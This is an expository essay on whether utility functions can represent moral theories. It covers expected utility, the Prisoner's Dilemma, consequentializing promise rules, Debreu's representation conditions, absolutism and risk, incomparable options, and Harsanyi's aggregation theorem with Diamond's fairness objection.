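# Utility functions and other mathematical models of morality

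## What a utility function is and what it would mean for it to model all of morality

A utility function assigns a real number to each option someone might choose, with higher numbers for options that are higher in some ranking. Economists mostly use utility functions to represent what people prefer. Moral philosophers also ask whether a moral theory, which sorts acts into permissible and impermissible, always amounts to an instruction to choose the option with the highest number. Utilitarianism seems to fit this description easily, since Jeremy Bentham's version requires people always to bring about the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Moral rules that mention no quantity are a better test of whether the description fits every theory.

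Suppose you have promised to help a friend move house on Saturday, and you could go, stay in bed or go hiking. In this situation, at least, the rule "never break a promise" has a very simple utility function, which assigns 1 to any option in which you keep the promise and 0 to any option in which you break it. You maximise it by helping your friend, which is what the rule requires.

A utility function that models a rule against breaking one's promises has to count only the promises of the person choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a case in which Abe could prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking one of his own. If the function subtracts 1 for every broken promise, whoever breaks it, Abe scores −1 if he breaks his promise and −2 if he keeps it. Maximising the function would then have him break his promise, which the rule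 forbids. If the function counts only Abe's promises, he scores 0 for keeping his word and −1 for breaking it, and Bert and Carl each need a function of their own.

Putting the rule this way can leave out the reason for an act. A friend who asks why you came expects to hear that you had promised. "Because coming scored 1" doesn't explain why you came, since coming scored 1 only because you had promised. Whether that matters depends on what the number is for, and writers on the subject have wanted it for different purposes.

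### Rankings and the numbers that represent them

An option is anything an agent can choose in a given situation, such as an act, a plan or a gamble. A ranking is a relation that specifies which options are at least as good as which. It is complete if it compares every pair of options. It is transitive if, whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, x is at least as good as z. A ranking that is both complete and transitive is an ordering. "Good" is a placeholder here, since you can rank holidays by how much you want them or acts by how seriously they wrong someone.

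A function u represents a ranking when, for any two options x and y,

u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ranks at least as high as y.

For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the ranking is an ordering, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains. The function is ordinal, meaning that its values show only the order of the options, so the promise rule could use 12 and −700 instead of 1 and 0.

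Numbers that only rank outcomes are not enough when the outcomes are uncertain. Suppose that going to a concert the night before the move gives you a one in five chance of oversleeping and breaking your promise. Score the concert with the promise kept 2, a quiet night with the promise kept 1, and the broken promise 0. The usual way to evaluate a gamble is by its expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's score times its probability. The concert gets 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and the quiet night gets 1, so you should go to the concert. Now score the same outcomes 11, 10 and 0, which keeps their order. The concert gets 0.8 × 11 = 8.8 and the quiet night gets 10, so you should stay at home.

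A utility function is cardinal if the sizes of the gaps between its numbers mean something, as well as their order. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, showed how to derive these gaps from the way a person ranks gambles. Suppose there are three outcomes, and the person ranks the middle one for certain level with a gamble that gives a 3/4 chance of the best and otherwise the worst. If the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, the middle one has utility 3/4. The choice of zero and unit is arbitrary. If the worst outcome is instead given 1 and the best 5, the middle one gets 4, and the two scales are related in the same way as Celsius and Fahrenheit. If someone would accept no risk at all of breaking a promise in order to go to a concert, no chance makes the gamble rank level with the certain outcome. This is one reason absolute prohibitions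 fit cardinal utility badly.

Utility in this sense is not a measure of happiness. The two are easily confused because Bentham's followers used "utility" to mean pleasure and the absence of pain. According to *Expected utility* (Quiggin, 2002), von Neumann and Morgenstern denied that the cardinal character of their function had any normative significance, and most advocates of expected utility agreed. Leonard Savage warned against confusing it with the older notion of utility where no risk is involved, and Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". In the Saturday example, the morning with the boxes scores 1 and the hike scores 0, however miserable the boxes make you.

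Ranking options doesn't determine which are permissible without a further rule. A permissibility verdict is a moral theory's statement that an option is or is not permissible in a given choice situation, and Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, call all of a theory's verdicts together its deontic content. A utility function gives verdicts when combined with the instruction to maximise, under which an option x is permissible exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every option y available in that situation. Among finitely many options, at least one always has the highest score, so maximising always permits something, even when a moral rule forbids every option. Suppose you have carelessly promised your Saturday to two friends. Every option now breaks a promise and scores 0, so maximising permits them all, whereas the promise rule, read strictly, forbids them all. One can change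 the function to count broken promises, so that breaking one scores higher than breaking two, but that gives a less strict rule than "never break a promise".

### Games, payoffs and the Prisoner's Dilemma

So far we have considered one person choosing alone, but much of morality concerns people whose results depend on one another. Game theory is the standard tool for modeling these situations. A game specifies the players, the strategies open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of strategies. The most famous game, the prisoner's dilemma, goes back to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher. In 1950, while working with the Rand Corporation, they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row.

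In the story that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) uses, Tanya and Cinque have robbed a bank and sit in separate cells. Each cares much more about their own freedom than about the other's welfare. A prosecutor offers both the same terms. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Game theorists call silence "cooperating" and confession "defecting". Let the payoffs be 5, 3, 1 and 0, with Tanya's first in each cell:

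| | Cinque cooperates | Cinque defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tanya cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Tanya defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Cinque cooperates, Tanya gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for her whatever he does, and the same is true for him. So they both defect and get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

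An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The only one here is mutual defection, where both players confess. A player who switched to silence would drop from 1 to 0, and in each of the other three cells someone would gain by switching to confession. This argument uses only the order of the payoffs, so ordinal utilities are enough. The sizes of the payoffs matter when the game is repeated. Two players who took turns exploiting each other would each average 2.5 a round, less than the 3 they get from steady cooperation.

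Both prisoners prefer the outcome in which they help each other to the equilibrium, in which neither helps. This led the philosopher David Gauthier, among others, to think that we can learn something important about the nature of morality from the game. The game also shows that an equilibrium, in which neither prisoner gains by changing course alone, doesn't settle whether either of them acts rightly.

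We should always state what a payoff measures, because adding the promise rule can change which choice is best. Suppose Tanya and Cinque promised each other that they would keep quiet, and each minds breaking that promise enough to take 3 off any outcome in which they themselves confess. Tanya's payoff for confessing falls from 5 to 2 if Cinque keeps quiet, and from 1 to −2 if he confesses. Keeping quiet gives her 3 and 0 in those cases, so it is now better whatever he does, and mutual silence becomes the equilibrium. A deduction of only 1.5 would not be enough, because confessing would then give her 3.5 and −0.5, which is still better than keeping quiet if Cinque keeps his promise, though not if he breaks it.

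If payoffs represent everything the players care about, two people who have promised to cooperate and take promises seriously enough are not in a Prisoner's Dilemma. But if payoffs represent only years of freedom, money or number of offspring, the promise doesn't change them, and we still need to explain why anyone would keep it.

The same example bears on a complaint by the philosopher Robert Solomon, which Alfano reports in *Ethics, Morality, and Game Theory*. Solomon thinks that game theory has been a disaster in ethics. He considers its "rational" agent a monster, and thinks that someone who reasons about maximising their self-interest when they should simply do the right thing has one thought too many. The charge of selfishness is mistaken, since the formalism doesn't require payoffs to be selfish. The objection about having one thought too many is harder to answer. A defender can say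 that the function represents the pattern of Tanya's choices, not her thoughts. That seems right, but it means that her actual reasons have to come from somewhere other than the function.

### What "exhaust" could mean

Someone who holds that utility functions capture all of morality may be making a claim about verdicts, about reasons or about value. People often treat arguments for the claim about verdicts as if they also supported the other two.

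The claim about verdicts is that every moral theory has a utility function whose maximisation permits exactly what the theory permits. There is a good case for this. Suppose a theory says that acts are right because they accord with God's will, and that God wills that people keep the Ten Commandments. If we rank every outcome in which the agent violates no commandment above every outcome in which she violates one, choosing a top-ranked outcome gives the same verdicts as the theory. Philosophers call this kind of construction consequentializing. Jamie Dreier and Douglas Portmore suggest that it works for every moral theory, or at least for every plausible one, while Campbell Brown argues that it has formal limits. They disagree about cases like the two promises for one Saturday.

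The claim about reasons is stronger: the function also supplies the theory's account of why permissible acts are permissible. Dietrich and List think that a ranking alone cannot do this. Saying that x is permissible and y is not "because x is better" leaves open what makes x better, and the ranking does not explain that. Portmore, though sympathetic to consequentializing, also holds that "moral theories are in the business of specifying what makes acts right".

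A utility function can represent which acts a moral theory permits without representing why it permits them. A Benthamite holds that an act is right because no alternative produces more happiness. Some religious believers hold that an act is right because God wills it, and that God, being good, wills the greatest happiness. Both theories permit exactly the same acts, so one utility function represents both. But if the believer became convinced that God wills cruelty, she would have to conclude that cruelty is right, while the Benthamite would have no reason to change his view of which acts are right.

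Dreier replies that such differences matter little. For him, two theories whose verdicts are necessarily the same are one view in two notations, as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are one temperature. He argues that we have no notion of a good outcome rich enough to differ from the notion of what we are to choose. If he is right, "it ranks highest" is another way of writing "it is what one ought to do", and a paraphrase of a verdict cannot also be the reason for it. The reply may defend the claim about verdicts against the charge that it leaves something out, but only by giving up the claim about reasons. Defending the claim about reasons requires a ranking with grounds of its own, such as an argument that Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises and so ought to prefer the outcome in which he keeps his word.

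Even if such grounds exist, and the function captures both what a theory permits and why, it need not show what is actually valuable, which is the third thing people have hoped for. Bentham's function is the best case, because it matches utilitarianism's verdicts and measures what utilitarians think makes acts right. Yet an egoist can write an equally well-behaved function that counts only her own pleasure, and nothing in the mathematics favours Bentham's function over hers.

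Even within a single theory, a higher number does not always mean a better result. Someone who accepts the promise rule can agree that one broken promise is a better result than two and still hold that Abe must not break his. The function that fits the rule then gives the better result the lower number. Dietrich and List accordingly separate axiological theories, which rate things as better or worse, from normative theories, which sort acts into permissible and impermissible. A function built to fit a normative theory need not be an axiology, even though it looks like one.

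Even a cardinal utility function doesn't measure how good anything is, only how it compares with the alternatives on one person's scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory gives the example of two people who rank every option the same way, including gambles, and so share a utility function. For one of them the options range from living hell to a dream come true, while for the other they range only from bad to quite bad.

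### Descriptive and normative morality

The word "morality" is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* distinguishes a descriptive sense, for codes of conduct that a society puts forward or an individual accepts, from a normative sense, for the code that all rational people would put forward under specified conditions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Morality* distinguishes more simply between what people judge to be good or bad and what actually is. An anthropologist who reports that a community condemns promise-breaking is making a claim about descriptive morality, and she can be right even if nobody is actually obliged to keep promises.

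The formal approaches divide roughly along this line. The normative ones include the attempt to write moral theories as utility functions, Dietrich and List's alternative of specifying which properties matter and how they weigh against each other, and the logics of obligation and rights. All of these concern what one ought to do according to some theory. Evolutionary game models are descriptive. They show under what conditions behaviour such as cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma would spread through a population, and a model in which nearly everyone ends up cooperating may help to explain a norm without giving anyone a reason to obey it. Reputation models, which describe how people judge one another's conduct, and work on which utility functions natural selection would favour are also descriptive.

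Some mathematical tools have both descriptive and normative uses. Economists have long used expected utility to describe how people decide, and philosophers use it to say how people should decide if they are to be rational, which is not yet a claim about morality. Game theory is also used in both ways. An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets the evolutionary work beside contractarianism, which holds that political institutions are justified to the extent that rational agents would agree to them under suitable conditions. In contractarianism, the bargaining model is part of an argument that people have reason to comply. The analysis of social stability is the hardest to classify. Which norms a society could sustain is a descriptive question, and using the answer to decide which norms are justified requires the further premise that lasting counts in a norm's favour.

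## Which moral rankings have a utility function

A complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options always has a utility function, but most moral theories have to rank infinitely many. Pain, for example, varies continuously in length and intensity, and even two outcomes yield infinitely many gambles, one for each probability. With infinitely many options, a complete and transitive ranking may have no utility function.

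### Debreu's conditions

In the 1950s the economist Gérard Debreu worked out when a ranking of infinitely many options has a utility function. His best-known result covers options described by a list of n real numbers, such as the welfare levels of n people. If a ranking of these lists is complete, transitive and continuous, it has a continuous utility function.

Transitivity rules out treating very small differences as no difference. Suppose you promised to be at your friend's house at nine in the morning, and you think that one more second of delay never makes things worse. Then arriving one second late is as good as arriving on time, two seconds late is as good as one, and after 18,000 steps, arriving at two in the afternoon is as good as arriving at nine. To avoid that conclusion, you have to give up either transitivity or the claim about seconds. The claim about seconds seems easier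 to give up, since the harm from a five-hour delay must occur at some point during it.

Continuity requires that if x ranks above y, then any option close enough to x also ranks above any option close enough to y. A view that gives rights strict priority over welfare breaks this condition. If each option is a pair (r, w), where r is how well it respects rights and w is how much welfare it produces, then the option with the higher r always ranks higher, and w matters only when the two are equal in r. This is called the lexicographic order. The pair (0, 100) ranks above (0, 0), but raising the second pair's r by any amount, however small, reverses the order.

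No function that takes real numbers as values represents this order, and the proof is short.

1. Suppose some function u did represent it. For every r, the pair (r, 1) ranks above (r, 0), so u(r, 1) is greater than u(r, 0), and there is a gap between the two numbers.
2. Every gap between two real numbers contains a fraction. Pick one in the gap for r and call it q(r).
3. Now take two levels of respect for rights, r and s, with r greater than s. Since (r, 0) ranks above (s, 1), we have q(r) > u(r, 0) > u(s, 1) > q(s). So different levels always get different fractions.
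4. Every real number would then have a fraction of its own. But one can list all the fractions one after another, and Georg Cantor proved that one cannot do this with the real numbers. There are too few fractions, so u does not exist.

The exact condition is a little weaker than Debreu's continuity. Varma (1989) states in *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions* that an ordering has a utility function if and only if it has a countable order-dense subset. This means that one can list some of the options so that, whenever x ranks above y, at least one listed option lies between them or is level with one of them. The lexicographic order fails this condition because the list would need an option at every level of r, and there are uncountably many levels.

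The proof works only because r varies continuously. If a theory counts rights violations, strict priority does have a utility function. Let n be the number of violations and set u = −n + w / (2(1 + |w|)). The second term lies between −½ and ½, so no amount of welfare makes up for one more violation. In practice, though, we seldom know how many violations an act will involve. At best we know their probabilities, which vary continuously. The proof therefore rules out a utility function for a theory that puts minimising the probability of a violation first and uses welfare only to break ties.

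### Absolute prohibitions and small risks

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms apply to rankings of gambles. They again require completeness and transitivity, plus two conditions about probability. A ranking that satisfies all four has a utility function whose expected value puts the gambles in the same order.

One of these conditions is independence. If p ranks at least as high as q, then a gamble between p and r ranks at least as high as a gamble between q and r with the same probabilities. Suppose a doctor should treat the sicker of two patients if only one dose of a drug arrives. Then, before the delivery, she should plan to treat the sicker patient in that case, whatever she plans to do if two doses arrive.

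The other condition is continuity in probabilities, or the Archimedean axiom. It requires that if p ranks above q and q above r, then some mixture of p and r ranks above q and another ranks below q. Marginal Revolution's *The Archimedean axiom* (2011) describes this as a willingness to accept a very small chance of a very bad outcome for some expected reward.

An ambulance driver can save her patient's leg only by speeding, which carries a one in a million chance of killing a pedestrian. Continuity requires that some chance of killing be small enough to justify speeding. An absolute ban on killing seems to deny this, although the ban as usually stated covers only acts that one knows to be killings. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, pressed absolutists to say what their view implies when one doesn't know whether an act will kill.

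*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) sets out three possible answers. The absolutist can forbid any act that might kill someone. This would stop the ambulance from speeding, but also from driving at all, since careful drivers sometimes kill people too. Huemer notes that an absolute duty to keep promises would then forbid every act, because any act might break a promise the agent has forgotten. Alternatively, the absolutist can forbid only acts that are certain to kill, but almost nothing is certain, so the ban would almost never apply.

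The remaining option is a threshold. Suppose the ban applies only when the chance of killing exceeds one in a thousand, and below that the driver may weigh the risk against the benefit. Each urgent trip, with its one-in-a-million risk, is then permissible. But over 1,001 such trips the chance of killing at least one person is 1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰¹, which is slightly more than one in a thousand. So the driver may make each trip but not all of them, and an ambulance service that plans a year's work plans something forbidden. If the threshold is raised to one half, the same problem arises at trip 693,147. Huemer makes the same point about criminal courts. Given enough trials, any court that convicts on less than certainty will almost certainly punish some innocent people.

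Absolutists have tried to avoid this problem by limiting the ban to intentional killing. The ambulance driver doesn't intend to hit anyone, and she can be fairly sure of that. But people can also be uncertain whether a victim is innocent. In Jackson and Smith's example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. Nobody can tell whether he is doing it on purpose. If the ban covers only killing the innocent, the person with the gun still needs to know how likely the skier's innocence has to be before the ban applies.

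Another model gives every forbidden act a utility of minus infinity. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* takes this model from Colyvan, Cox and Steele. Multiplying minus infinity by one in a million still gives minus infinity, so expected utility would rank speeding in an ambulance, with a tiny risk of killing someone, level with committing murder for certain. Tarsney therefore replaces expected utility with stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of moral merit, and more likely to reach some level.

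In his example, you have tickets to a game this afternoon but may have promised to help Petunia paint her house. Keeping a promise ranks highest, breaking one ranks lowest, and if you made no promise, going to the game is better than painting. Let p be the probability that you promised. The probability of an outcome at least as good as going to the game having made no promise is p if you paint and 1 − p if you go to the game. At every other level where the two options' probabilities differ, painting has the higher one, so painting dominates exactly when p is at least one half.

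This gives the threshold a rationale, which earlier threshold views lacked. But the threshold is very high. If we treat the skier in the same way, dominance doesn't rule out shooting him when there is a 40 per cent chance that he is innocent, a result that people who believe in absolute prohibitions are unlikely to have intended. Tarsney also admits that his answer to the problem of accumulating risks doesn't fully fit our intuitions.

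Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* proves that some of this trouble is unavoidable for any absolutism that judges an act by its own risks alone, whatever the alternatives. Such a theory cannot simultaneously give a verdict on every act, forbid some risks short of certainty, permit some risks above zero, and treat a series of acts in the same way as a single act with the same risks. The result does not rule out an absolutism that compares each act with its alternatives. For example, a rule to choose whatever carries the least risk of killing always permits at least one act.

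That rule corresponds to the standard mathematical fix. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) describes Melvin Hausner's result, which drops continuity from the axioms. Each outcome then gets a list of numbers instead of a single number. One takes the expected value of each entry and orders the resulting lists like words in a dictionary. For the ambulance driver, let the first entry be −1 if she kills someone and 0 otherwise, and let the second be 1 if the patient keeps his leg and 0 if he doesn't. Speeding gets (−0.000001, 1). If driving normally halves the risk, it gets (−0.0000005, 0) and ranks higher.

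Unlike a utility of minus infinity, these lists distinguish a small chance of killing from a large one. But the second entry matters only when the first entries are exactly equal, so the driver would have to slow down even if she had a thousand patients on board. Real risks are almost never exactly equal, so welfare almost never affects the decision.

### Incomparable options

Completeness fails if neither of two options is better and they aren't equally good either. Joseph Raz's example is a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. For a moral example, suppose your friend releases you from your promise, and you can spend Saturday either helping her move or sitting with a lonely neighbour. Perhaps neither is better. Now suppose her van is slightly bigger, so your help would get her settled ten minutes sooner. Helping is now slightly better than it was, but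 it may still not be better than sitting with the neighbour. If it isn't, the original options were not equally good, because any improvement to one of two equally good options makes it better than the other.

The philosopher Ruth Chang calls this the small-improvement argument. If it is sound, no utility function represents your ranking, because any number is greater than, less than or equal to any other. Giving the two original options equal scores ranks the improved option above the one that wasn't improved, and giving them different scores ranks one original above the other.

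The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* collects several replies. One is that the options are comparable but we don't know how they compare, in which case the utility function exists and we don't know its values. John Broome and others hold that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is, so it is indeterminate which option is better or whether they are equal. *The small improvement argument* (2008) and Gustafsson (2013) both contend that the argument fails to rule this out. Chang thinks that such options are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She argues that Mozart is clearly more creative than some bad sculptor, and that one can get from the bad sculptor to Michelangelo by small steps, none of which could make comparison impossible. If Chang is right, the options are comparable, but giving each one a single number cannot represent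 how they compare.

The vagueness reply explains why the cases feel the way they do without adding a new relation. But it doesn't restore a single utility function, because there are many precise ways to draw the line, each with its own utilities.

Economists have doubted completeness from the start. *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017) reports that von Neumann and Morgenstern found the axiom "very dubious". *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a theory of expected utility that does without it. A single function gives the better of two comparable gambles the higher number, but a gamble with a higher number is not always better, since the two may be incomparable. Aumann (1964) later published a correction showing that one of his theorems was false as stated and held only under stronger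 assumptions.

Recovering an incomplete ranking exactly requires several utility functions. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok show in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* that a set of utility functions represents such a ranking if it meets the other axioms and the set of prizes is mathematically well behaved (a compact metric space). One gamble ranks at least as high as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as great under every function in the set.

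Two functions are enough for the Saturday example:

| | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Help your friend | 2 | 1 |
| Help your friend, with the bigger van | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Sit with your neighbour | 1 | 2 |

Both functions rank the bigger van above the smaller one, but they rank the neighbour differently relative to the vans. With two functions, "maximise" no longer has a clear meaning. The natural substitute is to choose any option that no alternative beats according to every function, but this rule can leave you worse off. You might plan to help with the bigger van, switch to the neighbour, and then switch to the smaller van once the bigger one is no longer available. The rule permits each switch because neither option beats the other according to both functions, yet you end up with a worse option than the one you started with.

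Under the definition used here, a utility function assigns one real number to each option, so lists and sets of functions don't qualify. Mathematicians often use the term more loosely. Rizza (2015) proves that the lexicographic order of pairs does have utility functions if their values can come from a number system larger than the real numbers. For example, the pair (r, w) can have utility u = r + εw, where ε is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number.

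A lexicographic list keeps much of the original idea of a utility function, since it still ranks every option against every other and there is still something to maximise. A set of functions, which ranks x at least as high as y exactly when x scores at least as high on every function, keeps much less. When no probabilities are involved, every transitive ranking can be represented this way. For each option z, let the function f_z assign 1 to every option that ranks at least as high as z and 0 to the rest. If x ranks at least as high as y, then by transitivity x scores at least as high as y on all of these functions. Conversely, if x scores at least as high on all of them, it does so on f_y, where y scores 1, so x ranks at least as high as y. If the view that all morality is maximisation allows sets of functions, it therefore amounts to little more than the claim that moral rankings are transitive.

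A ranking of gambles must also satisfy independence. McCarthy and colleagues show that if a ranking satisfies a strong form of independence, it can be represented by lists of numbers even when it is neither complete nor continuous.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Independence is also central to Harsanyi's attempt to derive moral conclusions from these axioms. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he argued that anyone who accepts the axioms for individuals and for society should rank social outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare took the summing for granted when they argued for utilitarianism.

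The theorem concerns a fixed group of people and has three premises:

- Each person's ranking of gambles satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so each person i has a utility function u_i.
- The moral or social ranking of the same gambles satisfies the axioms too, so it also has a utility function, W.
- If everyone ranks two gambles level, so does society. If everyone ranks p at least as high as q and someone ranks it higher, society ranks p higher. This is the Pareto principle, applied before anyone knows how the gambles will turn out.

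It follows that, up to an added constant, W = α₁u₁ + … + αₙuₙ for some positive weights α₁, …, αₙ.

If each person has the same expected utility under two gambles, then by the Pareto principle society ranks the gambles equally, so W depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two gambles, each person's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities under the two, and the same is true of society's. So the value of W at the average of two lists is the average of its values at those lists, and the only functions with this property are weighted sums plus a constant.

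The theorem allows unequal weights. Making them equal requires impartiality and a common scale, because the unit of each person's utility function is arbitrary. If we double Ann's numbers, we have to halve her weight to keep the same moral ranking. None of this settles whether the numbers measure how well Ann's life goes.

Under these premises, society cannot give any weight to how equally benefits are distributed. For example, a hospital can give a kidney to Ann, which is worth 1 to her and 0 to Ben, or to Ben, which is worth 1 to him and 0 to her. It can instead give both of them a treatment worth 0.5 to each. Ann and Ben each rank the treatment equal to a coin toss for the kidney, so by the Pareto principle society must do the same. Society's utility for the coin toss is the average of its utilities for the two kidney outcomes, which are equal if society is impartial. Society must therefore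 rank the treatment equal to giving Ann the kidney.

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that tossing a coin and giving Ann the kidney outright aren't equally good. Segal, in *Randomization and Fairness Axioms and Objections*, gives the arithmetic for such a case. If Ann gets the kidney, the utilities sum to 1 + 0 = 1, and if Ben gets it, they sum to 0 + 1 = 1. If the hospital tosses a coin, each has an expected utility of 0.5, and the sum is again 1. For Harsanyi the three policies are equally good, but most people think the coin toss is fairer, and better for that reason.

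Diamond objects to the independence axiom for society. Suppose a hospital can either toss a fair coin to decide whether Ann or Ben gets a kidney, or give it to Ann however the coin lands. If the coin lands heads, Ann gets the kidney under both policies. If it lands tails, Ben gets it under the fair policy and Ann gets it under the unfair one, and these outcomes are equally good. Independence therefore requires us to rank the two policies equally. Someone who prefers the toss cares about what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way.

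A formula can include this preference by applying a curved function to each person's expected utility before adding. With square roots, the coin toss gets √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41, and giving Ann the kidney gets 1. The formula satisfies the Pareto principle but violates independence for society. Harsanyi was unwilling to give up independence, and in his 1975 response he denied that ethics is exempt from the rules of rational choice. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin, 1994) cites this response alongside Amartya Sen's elaboration of Diamond's criticism.

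A common reply is to redescribe the outcomes, so that "Ben loses a fair toss" differs from "Ben never had a chance". *Fairness and risk attitudes* concedes that this reply has some merit, but leaves open whether any redescription can accommodate Diamond's judgement without contradiction. The paper also explores giving up expected utility for individuals as well as for society. Suppose Ann and Ben each value a half chance of the kidney at 0.6 instead of 0.5. The coin toss then totals 1.2 and beats the alternatives, so we can prefer it while still adding up individual values. But this seems to make fairness depend on people's taste for risk. If Ann and Ben were cautious and valued a half chance at 0.4, the coin toss would total 0.8 and would be worse than giving Ann the kidney.

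The Pareto premise also has problems when people disagree about the facts. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler observe in *Utilitarian Aggregation* that Harsanyi's framework presupposes that everyone faces the same lotteries, but outside casinos people often disagree about the odds. Suppose a couple are considering a move to a town neither of them knows. He likes heat and is 90 per cent sure the town is hot, while she likes cold and is 90 per cent sure it is cold. Each gets 1 from a climate they like and −2 from one they don't, so each expects 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 from moving, against 0 from staying. Both want to go, so by the Pareto principle, moving is better. But whatever the climate is, one of them gets 1 and the other −2, for a total of −1. Mongin (2016) calls such agreement "spurious unanimity" and argues that society has no good reason to respect it.

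## Rewriting moral theories as the maximisation of value

Harsanyi derived a moral theory from axioms about rankings. Philosophers who consequentialize instead start from a moral theory that contains no ranking, such as the promise rule, and build a ranking of outcomes that matches its verdicts.

This requires a broad notion of an outcome. Utilitarians usually count only what an act causes, because only pleasure and pain matter to them. Consequentializers count everything that would be true if the agent performed the act, including that he broke a promise. They can then say, as the philosopher A. C. Ewing did in 1948, that breaking a promise is bad in itself. This explains why you shouldn't break a promise when breaking it would produce exactly as much happiness as keeping it.

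### A ranking for Abe

Counting broken promises as bad doesn't explain why Abe must keep his promise when breaking it would stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. A ranking that counts every broken promise equally favours Abe breaking his, since that leaves one broken promise instead of two. Treating broken promises as worse only strengthens the case for breaking it.

The trouble is that this ranking is neutral, meaning that it is the same for everyone. The usual repair, which Amartya Sen defended in 1983, is to let the ranking depend on who is doing the ranking. Suppose each person gives a broken promise of their own a weight of 5 and anyone else's a weight of 1:

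| | Bystander | Abe | Bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abe keeps his promise, Bert and Carl break theirs | −2 | −2 | −6 |
| Abe breaks his promise, Bert and Carl keep theirs | −1 | −5 | −1 |

Abe now ranks keeping his promise higher, although Bert and the bystander rank it lower. The function also gives some weight to other people's promises, so under this function Abe should break his own if that would stop six others from breaking theirs. Someone who wants no exceptions can set that weight to zero.

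A ranking relative to the agent can still require acts that many opponents of consequentialism would forbid. Suppose that by breaking a promise today, Abe would stop himself from breaking two next month. If each broken promise has a weight of 5, breaking today's scores −5 and keeping it scores −10, so he should break it. Paul Hurley's *Consequentializing and Deontologizing* describes the answer that Jennie Louise and others give, which is to make the ranking relative to the time as well. If today's promise has a weight of 5 today and the others have a weight of 1, breaking it scores −5 and keeping it scores −2. But Abe then has a different utility function at each moment, and they can conflict. If next month he could break one promise to prevent himself from breaking two later, breaking it would score higher than keeping it on today's function but lower on next month's.

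Tom Dougherty and Kieran Setiya have looked for a neutral ranking that gives the right verdict. On one version, breaking a promise to prevent other broken promises is especially bad, so everyone should prefer that Abe keep his. *Consequentializing Constraints* rejects this as deeply implausible, because it would mean that even the bystander, who has promised nothing, should hope that two promises are broken instead of one.

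The philosopher Mark Schroeder objects to rankings relative to the agent, saying he doesn't understand what "better relative to Abe" means. It can't mean better for Abe, who may suffer by keeping his promise, and it doesn't mean better overall. The usual answer is that an outcome is better relative to Abe if he ought to prefer it. Jamie Dreier points out that it seems fitting for you to prefer your children's safety to my children's, and for me to prefer the reverse. This gives the phrase a meaning, but it remains to be shown that Abe's relation to his promise is like a parent's relation to a child.

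### Two rankings for optional sacrifice

Common moral opinion also allows people to choose between their own good and other people's. Suppose you have a severe headache, a stranger has a mild one, and you have one aspirin left. Utilitarianism requires you to take it yourself, since that relieves more pain. Most people think you may give it to the stranger instead.

Theodore Sider's self/other utilitarianism allows this by using two rankings. One ranks outcomes by how good they are overall, and the other by how good they are for everyone except the agent. An act is permissible unless some alternative would have an outcome that ranks higher on both.

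This permits you to give away the aspirin, but not to favour yourself when that is worse overall. Suppose you own two painkiller tablets and are in moderate pain. You would need both because you have built up a tolerance, but each of two strangers in the same pain would need only one. Giving the tablets away is better overall and better for others, so Sider's theory forbids you to take them. Douglas Portmore describes a theory, Schefflerian utilitarianism, that permits it. The theory keeps the ranking by other people's good but replaces the overall ranking with one that counts the agent's own good ten times. If we score relief from the severe headache at 10, the mild one at 2 and the moderate pain at 6, we get:

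| | Good overall | Good for others | Total with own good counted ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the aspirin | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Give the aspirin away | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Take both tablets | 6 | 0 | 60 |
| Give the tablets away | 12 | 12 | 12 |

In each case, neither option beats the other in both of the last two columns, so you may choose either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the number ten looks arbitrary. With that number, you may keep a dose that would otherwise relieve ten strangers in the same pain, but not one that would relieve eleven. Portmore and others have developed more sophisticated versions to meet this objection.

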